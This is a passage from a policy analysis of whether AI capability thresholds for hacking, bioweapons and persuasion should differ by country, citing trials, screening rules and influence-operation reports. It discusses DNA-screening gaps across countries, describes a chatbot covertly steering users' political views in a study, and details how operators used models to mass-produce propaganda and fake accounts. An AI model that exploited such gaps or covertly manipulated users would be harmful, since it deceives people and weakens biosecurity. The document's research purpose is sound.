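But the patch protects only those who install it, and they have less time to do so than they used to. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) cites industry data on widely exploited flaws. In 2018 and 2019, attackers began exploiting these flaws an average of about two months after disclosure. By 2023, the average had fallen to five days.

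Organisations that patch slowly suffer most when attackers need less time to exploit a published flaw. Suppose one organisation installs patches every 90 days and another every 30 days, and that a flaw can become public at any point in either cycle. If attackers need 60 days, the first organisation is exposed for an average of 5 days per flaw and the second is never exposed. If attackers need only 5 days, the averages rise to about 40 days and 10 days. An organisation that installs every patch within three days is never exposed in either case.

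Faster attacks widen the gap between organisations that patch quickly and those that patch slowly, even though all of them get the same patch. But when attackers exploit a flaw before anyone has published it, no patch exists yet, so a country that patches quickly has no advantage, and detection and recovery matter more.

A patch can make an organisation less safe until it installs it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old version. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026. Those patches protect people who install them quickly, but they also give attackers a longer list of weaknesses to try against everyone else. So a country can become more exposed because defenders elsewhere are using AI well.

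This effect is a reason to help slow organisations install patches rather than to find fewer flaws. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google had it fixed before attackers could use it. Every SQLite user could benefit, including those in countries without AI developers.

### Who gets the tools and the warnings

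Defenders gain less from AI if they cannot get the best models or lack the staff to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski point to research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and little money. These organisations cannot take advantage of AI themselves but face attackers who use it. Woodward and Rogoyski think whole countries can end up in the same position because of high prices, poor infrastructure or another state's decision. In June 2026, for example, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

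Britain shows what a well-resourced state can do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes its work with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how the government gave its own teams access to leading models, which they used to build tools that check public government code for flaws. To copy this, another government would need access to the models and programmers who can tell real flaws from false alarms and repair the real ones. Even for Britain, AI tools remain unreliable and hard to fit safely into working systems.

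IBM's annual study of data breaches found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Some of that saving may come from better staff and backups, which organisations that can afford these tools probably also have. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a small ministry would save from the tools alone.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Many of these organisations were large American technology companies. This was a reasonable way to protect many people quickly, because those companies make software used worldwide. It does much less for software that only one country uses, because these companies are unlikely to check, for example, a tax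 system that a ministry commissioned from a local firm.

Countries' access to warnings can be as unequal as their defences. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The news site The Record reports that the United States had also briefed Britain's cyber agency.

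Keeping the details secret may well be right, because publishing them could help attackers more than defenders. Other governments can also follow the public advice to adopt the newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected. But a government that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. A country with few engineers needs this information most, because it cannot replace everything at once.

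In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), the statement had few details and mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. Such advice reaches everyone and is sound for any country, but organisations that could not already follow it would still need money and staff to do so.

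### Whether a small state can defend itself by design

Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, shows that small countries need not be easy targets. In 2007 it suffered what Raieste and colleagues call the first national-scale cyberattack, and it has faced a much larger adversary ever since. They argue that AI has put most countries in Estonia's position, with more attacks than they can handle. Such countries cannot win by matching attackers' spending, so they should make each attack less profitable.

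Their doctrine has six parts, in the order a state should carry them out:

1. Choose the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the state itself, and rehearse a fallback for each.
2. Protect the services on which digital trust depends so well that breaking them costs more than attackers can afford.
3. Set security standards for all regulated organisations, and give a regulator the power to suspend unsafe services.
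4. Give defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, subject to later review.
5. Train a reserve that extends from professionals to students and ordinary citizens.
6. Tell the public about attacks promptly, so that attackers gain less from sowing distrust.

The aim is to prevent any single attack from becoming a national crisis, not to keep out every attacker. This is a better standard for comparing countries than whether their networks are hardened. By this standard, the weeks of disruption to Costa Rica's taxes and trade in 2022 mattered more than the Conti break-in at the finance ministry that caused them. A rehearsed way to run customs without the main computer system would have reduced the damage whatever tools the criminals had used.

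A poor country could do some of this. Choosing essential functions and practising with paper forms take time and political attention, but not a large security industry. The rest is harder to copy. A regulator that can suspend a bank's service needs expert staff and enough independence to withstand the bank's objections. Emergency powers for defenders are safe only if courts can review them, and a reserve is of little use without people to train it. Estonia has had since 2007 to build these institutions.

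Estonian cybersecurity officials and employees of Nortal, a technology company with a public-sector business, helped write the doctrine and have reasons to present it favourably. They have more practical experience than most outside critics, but a country that adopted all six policies would still need its own evidence that the policies worked there.

Countries without Estonia's institutions could share some of the work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger together, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling capability by region. Several small island states could jointly pay for a 24-hour response team, although each state would have to trust the team with details of its own weaknesses. The team could also test software that only those states use, if a developer gave it access to a suitable model.

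Developers could add a lower threshold for hacking, reached when a model can reliably take over a weakly defended network such as The Last Ones. It would have to apply in every country, because attacks cross borders. Developers would achieve little by restricting only their own models at this point, since downloadable models can already complete such attacks. They could instead use the threshold as a signal to warn governments, offer the model to vetted defenders in poorly protected countries, and give them time to prepare before releasing a stronger model.

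## Biological thresholds and unequal health systems

Biological harm depends more on place than harm from software flaws does. A flaw in Windows exposes computers in every country at once, while biological agents travel with people, parcels and laboratory supplies. A contagious disease can still kill people far from where it began, but a poison or toxin mostly harms people near the place of release.

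### What the thresholds measure

Six large developers use nearly the same basic threshold for biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model crosses it if it gives people with limited scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon than other available resources do. Several developers also have a higher threshold for helping experts. Anthropic's refers to rare specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds worldwide.

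These thresholds measure knowledge and skill, and the companies make assumptions about the attacker's other circumstances. In 2025, Anthropic assumed for its lower threshold that attackers had funding and up to a year. For its current higher threshold, it assumes a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The thresholds leave out local access to laboratories, controls on ordering synthetic DNA and the quality of policing, which affect whether someone can make a weapon. They also leave out disease surveillance and hospital capacity, which affect how many people a weapon harms.

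The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information may not be enough for an attack, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also says developers should consider protections along the whole supply chain, many of which do not involve AI. These protections vary between countries, but the Forum does not discuss adjusting for these differences.

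A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much they can matter. Suppose an attacker has to complete the laboratory work (probability w), obtain the materials (m) and escape the police (e). The chance of success is:

P = w × m × e

Suppose a model raises w from 5% to 7% everywhere. In a country with strict controls, where m is 0.1 and e is 0.5, P rises from 0.25% to 0.35%. In a country with loose controls, where m is 0.8 and e is 0.9, it rises from 3.6% to about 5%. The model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 in both countries, but the increase in percentage points is about 14 times as large in the second. A threshold for uplift would therefore treat the two countries alike if it used ratios, but not if it used percentage points.

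Countries with weak hospitals don't always have loose controls. A country with few hospitals usually has few well-equipped laboratories, so its residents may be less able to make a weapon than students at a rich university. If thresholds were strictest where weapons are easiest to make, some of the strictest thresholds might apply in rich countries.

### What happened when beginners did the laboratory work

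*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

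Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

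AI helped much more in tests done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it did not help with long written answers about virology. AI may have helped less in the laboratory partly because text is a poor way to teach manual skills. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

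The laboratory trial provides little evidence about today's models because it mainly tested models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial provides even less evidence about differences between countries. The researchers recruited people around Boston who could follow technical instructions in English, and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so participants didn't have to find a supplier or avoid the police. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer, and there appears to be no published trial of this kind from a low- or middle-income country.

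The effect of AI could be larger or smaller in such a country. People who find few good videos in their own language may gain more from a model that can explain each step. But if the power fails or supplies arrive late, good advice may make little difference. Researchers could repeat the trial in Nairobi or Dhaka with the same tasks, first supplying everything, as in Massachusetts, and then having participants rely on a typical local teaching laboratory. The difference between the results would show how much local conditions limit uplift.

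### How the spread of harm changes the threshold

How quickly a country notices an outbreak of a contagious agent may matter more to other countries than how good its hospitals are. Suppose cases double every five days. If the country notices after 20 days, there are 16 cases for each original one, and health workers may be able to find and isolate them all. After 60 days there are about 4,100, and some of those infected have probably travelled abroad. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) report in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that 26 countries had found COVID-19 cases imported from China within about seven weeks of the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO).

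In the worked example of countries A and B, the risk of a worldwide catastrophe justified separate thresholds only if a country's defences changed its probability. Good disease surveillance can lower that probability. Suppose an outbreak escapes control 40% of the time if it starts in A and 80% of the time if it starts in B. If attackers always release the agent in their own country and catastrophe is the only harm that matters, B's threshold should be half of A's. But an attacker who wants a pandemic can travel to B, where surveillance is slower. If all attackers do this, their outbreaks escape control 80% of the time whichever country they come from, and both countries need the same strict threshold.

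Contagious agents are therefore a strong case for a uniform threshold that assumes slow detection, because an outbreak can spread from the country slowest to detect it to all the others. As in the earlier example, better defences in B would raise the threshold in both countries.

Accidents complicate this argument. A beginner who became infected while trying to make a weapon would probably start an outbreak near home, so poor surveillance in the user's own country would add to the risk. A lower threshold there could protect people everywhere, provided the developer could keep people in that country from using the model.

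That protection would also hinder some medical work in countries with poor disease surveillance, which often have many infectious diseases to study. A filter that blocks dangerous biology can also block a doctor's legitimate question. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. If it made the filters stricter in Uganda, a hospital laboratory in Kampala would need to be able to get an exemption as easily as one in Boston.

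Developers can also help with surveillance. For models that cross its higher biological threshold, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations for early detection and response with policymakers. The policy does not specify which countries' policymakers. They should include health ministries in countries where outbreaks go unnoticed longest, because earlier detection there would protect everyone.

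Local health capacity matters more when an agent doesn't spread between people. Anthrax rarely does. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people exposed to the letters or to contaminated mail fell ill, and five died. Health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed. A country without enough antibiotics, or without laboratories to identify the cause quickly, would probably have had more deaths from the same letters.

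Suppose a release of poison affects 200 people in each of two cities in different countries. Ten die in the first city, which has enough antidote and intensive-care beds, and 80 die in the second, which doesn't. If attackers strike at home and attempts rise in proportion to capability, the second country's threshold should be one-eighth of the first's to keep expected deaths equal. This is the best biological case for a context-dependent threshold, although it is weaker if attackers can post or carry the poison abroad.

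But 80 deaths are probably too few to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy, so its thresholds may not apply. A developer can refuse to help with smaller attacks, such as poisonings, in every country without setting a separate threshold for each one.

### Whether preparedness scores predict deaths

A developer that wanted to adjust thresholds for differences in health systems would need to compare those systems. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, produced by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, uses public information to give 195 countries a score out of 100. It covers prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which includes how well a government works. In the WHO's voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), outside experts assess a country's abilities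 in 19 technical areas. The WHO designed the JEE to help a country track its own progress, not to compare countries.

COVID-19 let researchers check whether these scores predict what happens in a pandemic. In an early study, Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores, which indicate better preparedness, tended to report more deaths per million in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After they adjusted for other factors, such as the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score significantly predicted deaths.

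The scores also poorly predicted how soon a country found its first case. Countries with more travel from China found cases sooner, whatever their preparedness. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, the risk of importing the virus explained about 63% of the variation in how soon countries found their first case.

*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship between scores and death rates in major EU countries and Britain reversed over the course of the pandemic. Higher scores were associated with higher death rates early on. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores were associated with lower death rates.

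Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for two problems in the early studies. Countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, which makes them look safer than they are. Richer countries also tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. So the researchers used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They then adjusted for age with a comparative mortality ratio:

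CMR = D / Σᵢ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here D is a country's excess deaths, uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the country's population in that group. A country that would have had 10,000 deaths at American rates but had 20,000 excess deaths has a ratio of 2.

The correlation between Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores and excess deaths was slightly positive before adjusting for age and clearly negative afterward. Among countries with similar incomes, each additional five points on the index was associated with an age-adjusted excess death ratio about 0.21 lower.

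| Study | Measure of deaths | Correlation with GHS Index |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths per million, first half of 2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported death rate, early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported death rate, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess death rate, 2020–2021, not adjusted for age | +0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths, 2020–2021, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

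This is good evidence that preparedness scores are informative, but not that they are accurate enough to set thresholds. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The index's measure of government effectiveness alone had a stronger correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36%. Ledesma and colleagues also failed to reproduce their result with excess death estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

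Much of the link may reflect wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. In most years it was not statistically significant in either group. The sample included too few poor countries to show much about the places where the differences might matter most.

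The index also works badly for islands. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that scores strongly predicted age-adjusted excess deaths elsewhere but had no meaningful relationship with them on islands. Some islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, which the index does not measure well. A developer that relied on the index could treat a well-protected island as one of the world's most vulnerable places.

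Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that preparedness scores are meant to find gaps a country can fill, such as a shortage of laboratories, and were never meant to predict outcomes. Good political leadership and public trust also affect how a country copes, but countries cannot hold each other to account for these. An American company that set a stricter threshold because it considered a government ineffective would be making a political judgement that the government would surely dispute.

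Contagious agents pose a more basic problem, because these studies mostly measure deaths inside a country, while a threshold for a pandemic agent depends on whether the country can stop an outbreak before it spreads abroad. A country with excellent hospitals could have few deaths and still export many cases. A developer could still use the scores to choose where to support disease surveillance, since a mistake would waste some money but not expose people to a more dangerous model.

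### Ordering DNA from the least strict country

Local laws could also affect how dangerous a model is by making materials harder to get. Companies sell synthetic DNA to researchers around the world, and those that screen orders check both the requested sequence and the customer.

On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a new DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders with government-tested software, verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also requires new machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised.

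The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy (王, 2026), the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall notes that the rule applies only in the United States and warns that people could misuse the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories.

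Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asked DNA suppliers to screen orders but did not legally require it. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make screening a legal duty throughout the EU. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research, but it is less clear whether it requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

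A customer refused by one supplier may therefore try another in a less strict country. American suppliers will report suspicious orders to federal authorities, but a supplier abroad may never learn of the refusal. Border checks are a weak backup. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, writes that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it.

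So a country's strict DNA rules are a poor reason to allow a more capable model there. In the earlier calculation, strict controls lowered m, the chance of obtaining materials, to 0.1. If people can easily order from a country where m is 0.8, the true value of m in the strict country may be much closer to 0.8. Developers should therefore assume that a determined user can reach a supplier that does not screen.

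Foreign suppliers may start screening to keep American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. This would work best for suppliers that sell to American universities, and less well for those that sell only in their own countries. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that existing treaties and a UN Security Council resolution already oblige states to adopt screening.

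Cost need not prevent screening, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free tools, but a small supplier would still need staff to investigate suspicious orders and someone to report them to. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. Even if it meets the 80% goal, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both, so developers would still have reason to assume that a determined user could find one of them.

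## Persuasion thresholds, languages and media systems

Persuasion depends on the audience more than hacking or biology does. An argument about Kenya's electricity prices may sway voters in Nairobi but will move few people in London. The audience also has to understand the language and come across the message, whether through radio, WhatsApp or a chatbot. So if any capability threshold should vary by country, it is most likely the one for persuasion.

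A model can change the minds of people who talk to it, or someone can use it to write posts, articles or scripts for others to read. In conversations, the user is also the audience, so the user's country is a good guide to where the harm will fall. It is often a poor guide for propaganda, because the propagandist may be in a different country from the readers.

### Why Google has a manipulation threshold and OpenAI does not

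Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. As it does for hacking, Google recommends only moderate security against model theft, in this case partly because the harm would develop more slowly.

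Google's framework refers to identified contexts but does not name any. An election in a particular country could be one, so the wording leaves room for local variation.

OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion, using four levels (OpenAI, 2023). A model at the Low level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at Medium matched typical human writing or a conversation with an ordinary person. At High, it would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The High level did not specify a country, but a speaker who could transform politics in Malaysia might have no influence in Moldova.

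In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement does not specify which criterion persuasion fails, but the last is a likely candidate, because opinions usually change slowly and people can hear the other side. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

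If OpenAI did remove persuasion because it works slowly, the same fact led Google to keep a threshold but ask for only moderate security, and OpenAI to drop its threshold. Both positions are easier to defend between elections than just before one. If a false story about a candidate spreads two days before a vote, opponents may have no time to answer it, and countries rarely hold a vote again. Whether anyone can remedy the harm therefore depends partly on the electoral calendar, which differs from country to country.

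### What the main experiments found

AI models can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

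The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and, in a later experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

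The final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

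Among participants who responded to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These models had passed OpenAI's 2023 threshold for Medium in text conversations, because they were more persuasive than ordinary people. It is less clear whether they had reached High, since a person who changes a whole country also has to get people's attention.

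For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

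The covert campaign shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains the chatbot's weak effect, because the estimated effect on people who encountered the arguments was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

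Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An American company that tried this could therefore lose customers to its rivals. That risk may protect users less in countries where the government allows only one chatbot, because dissatisfied users would have fewer alternatives.

### Evidence from other countries

These experiments took place in Britain and the United States, and few comparable ones have been run elsewhere. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the best-known exception, covered national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In each country, participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The model moved opposing voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, but by no more than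 about 4 points in the United States.

The same kind of conversation can therefore have more than twice as large an effect in one country as in another, but the cause is harder to identify. Most Americans already had firm opinions of Donald Trump, which may explain the smaller effect there better than their language or media does. A test before a different American election might have produced a different result.

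None of these studies included people in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. They cover four fairly rich countries, too few to set a persuasion threshold for Kenya or Bangladesh. A model that writes clumsy Bengali may persuade fewer people. But if the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a model could make many inaccurate claims in Bengali and still be persuasive.

Researchers could separate the effect of language from that of country by randomly assigning bilingual Kenyans to discuss a proposal with a model in Swahili or English, and having people in Britain discuss the same proposal with it in English. Comparing the two Kenyan groups would show the effect of language. Comparing the Kenyans who used English with the Britons would show the effect of all the other differences between the two countries, including how familiar people were with the proposal.

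### Why a persuasion score does not predict an election

The effect of a conversation is only one part of a model's effect on a country. A simple formula for the average change in voters' support is:

M = q × e × k

Here *q* is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, *e* is its average immediate effect, and *k* is the share of that effect that remains on election day.

Suppose *e* is 10 points in two countries. In the first, a campaign reaches 2% of voters ten months before the election, and 14% of the effect remains, about the share Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Average support changes by 10 × 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.028 points. In the second, the campaign reaches 20% of voters in the final week and 90% of the effect remains, so support changes by 1.8 points. The second figure is about 64 times the first, although the model is equally persuasive in both countries.

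A capability test measures only *e*. The value of *q* depends on how people get their news and whom they talk to. In India and Brazil, for example, political campaigns heavily use messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where a persuasive model could hold private conversations with many voters at once. In a country where most people rely on the radio, a campaign would need a station to broadcast its message, and listeners could not reply.

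### What influence operations produced and whom they reached

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6. The table lists six of the nine.

| Main audience | Operator | What Claude helped to produce | Reach |
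|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui | Daily content for a radio station | 4 |
| Several countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo | French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysia | Technology company in Istanbul | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
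| Kenya | One person, probably in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| United Nations bodies and people following the war in Sudan | Person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written testimony and dossiers, alongside about 300 fake accounts | 3 |

These ratings measure how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, including 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, but most of the network's articles got little response from real people. The Kenyan operator had Claude write posts that praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise and claimed that the opposition was breaking apart. Anthropic found no sign that these posts reached anyone outside a network of fake accounts and paid local influencers.

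The operation in the Central African Republic received the highest rating because it had a radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, before language models could write convincing news. Claude made it cheaper to produce pro-Russian and anti-French stories, but the station already had listeners. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

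Anthropic often detects operations during preparation and stopped several before they could build an audience. Their low ratings may therefore reflect early detection as well as weak content. The company also cannot see operations that use other developers' models, including models that people run on their own computers.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread further. They scored 4 and 5 out of 6 and were the first that OpenAI had rated high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

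Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

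Much of the Russian centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know who they worked for. The Iranian articles reached readers through existing outlets. Both operations relied on the credibility of real people and institutions, which a more persuasive model would not have provided. A threshold for persuasive ability might have done little to stop them, because a fairly ordinary model can write a fake document or a news article.

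Elaborate preparation does not guarantee an audience either. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a front institute, IBI, that had purported experts and claimed a partnership with UNICEF, which UNICEF denied. Most of IBI's posts got few views. In a June 2026 case, OpenAI found no evidence that Chinese-linked campaigns against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

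### Which local differences have evidence behind them

Election timing has the best support. Persuasion fades over months, so a campaign shortly before a vote should have more effect than the same campaign a year earlier. Operators seem to plan accordingly. Russian state media spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and the Kenyan operator was preparing for the 2027 election. Election dates are also public, so they are easier to use in a safeguard than a country's level of trust or education.

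There is also good evidence that hostile states target particular countries. Russian operators concentrated on Moldova and the Central African Republic, where they had media outlets and political interests. This targeting affects how many attempts a country faces and how many people each attempt reaches, but it does not show that people there are easier to persuade.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger covert effect among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They also didn't measure trust in newspapers or broadcasters. Low trust in the media could make people easier or harder to persuade. People who distrust their national broadcaster may believe a fake local news site, or they may distrust that too.

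Fact-checking should matter more where audiences cannot recognise false claims themselves, and the British participants mostly could not. But the British experiment did not include fact-checkers, so it did not measure how much they would have helped. Even where fact-checkers work in the local language, they cannot check a private conversation with a chatbot as they can a radio broadcast.

Evidence about content moderation in different languages is similarly indirect. The Bangladeshi operator planned a continuous supply of false Bengali news for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on all three platforms. Testing whether moderation was weaker in Bengali than in English would require posting comparable material in both languages and recording how long it stayed online.

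The Institute for Security Studies argues that low digital literacy and slow regulation leave African countries especially exposed to AI-driven influence campaigns. This is plausible, and the African cases show that operators are attempting such campaigns. But while poor digital skills can make fake news sites harder to recognise, they can also limit how often people use chatbots, which would reduce their exposure to persuasive conversations. Without experiments in those countries, a developer could not tell how much lower to set a persuasion threshold there.

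### Operators in other countries

Restricting a model in the target country often does not affect the people who misuse it. A company in Turkey ran the Malaysian campaign, and an agency in France wrote about the Democratic Republic of Congo. A stricter threshold in Malaysia would have taken the model away from Malaysian journalists and fact-checkers while the operators in Istanbul kept their access. This matches the case in the worked example where most attacks target other countries and the country with the stronger defences needs the stricter rule.

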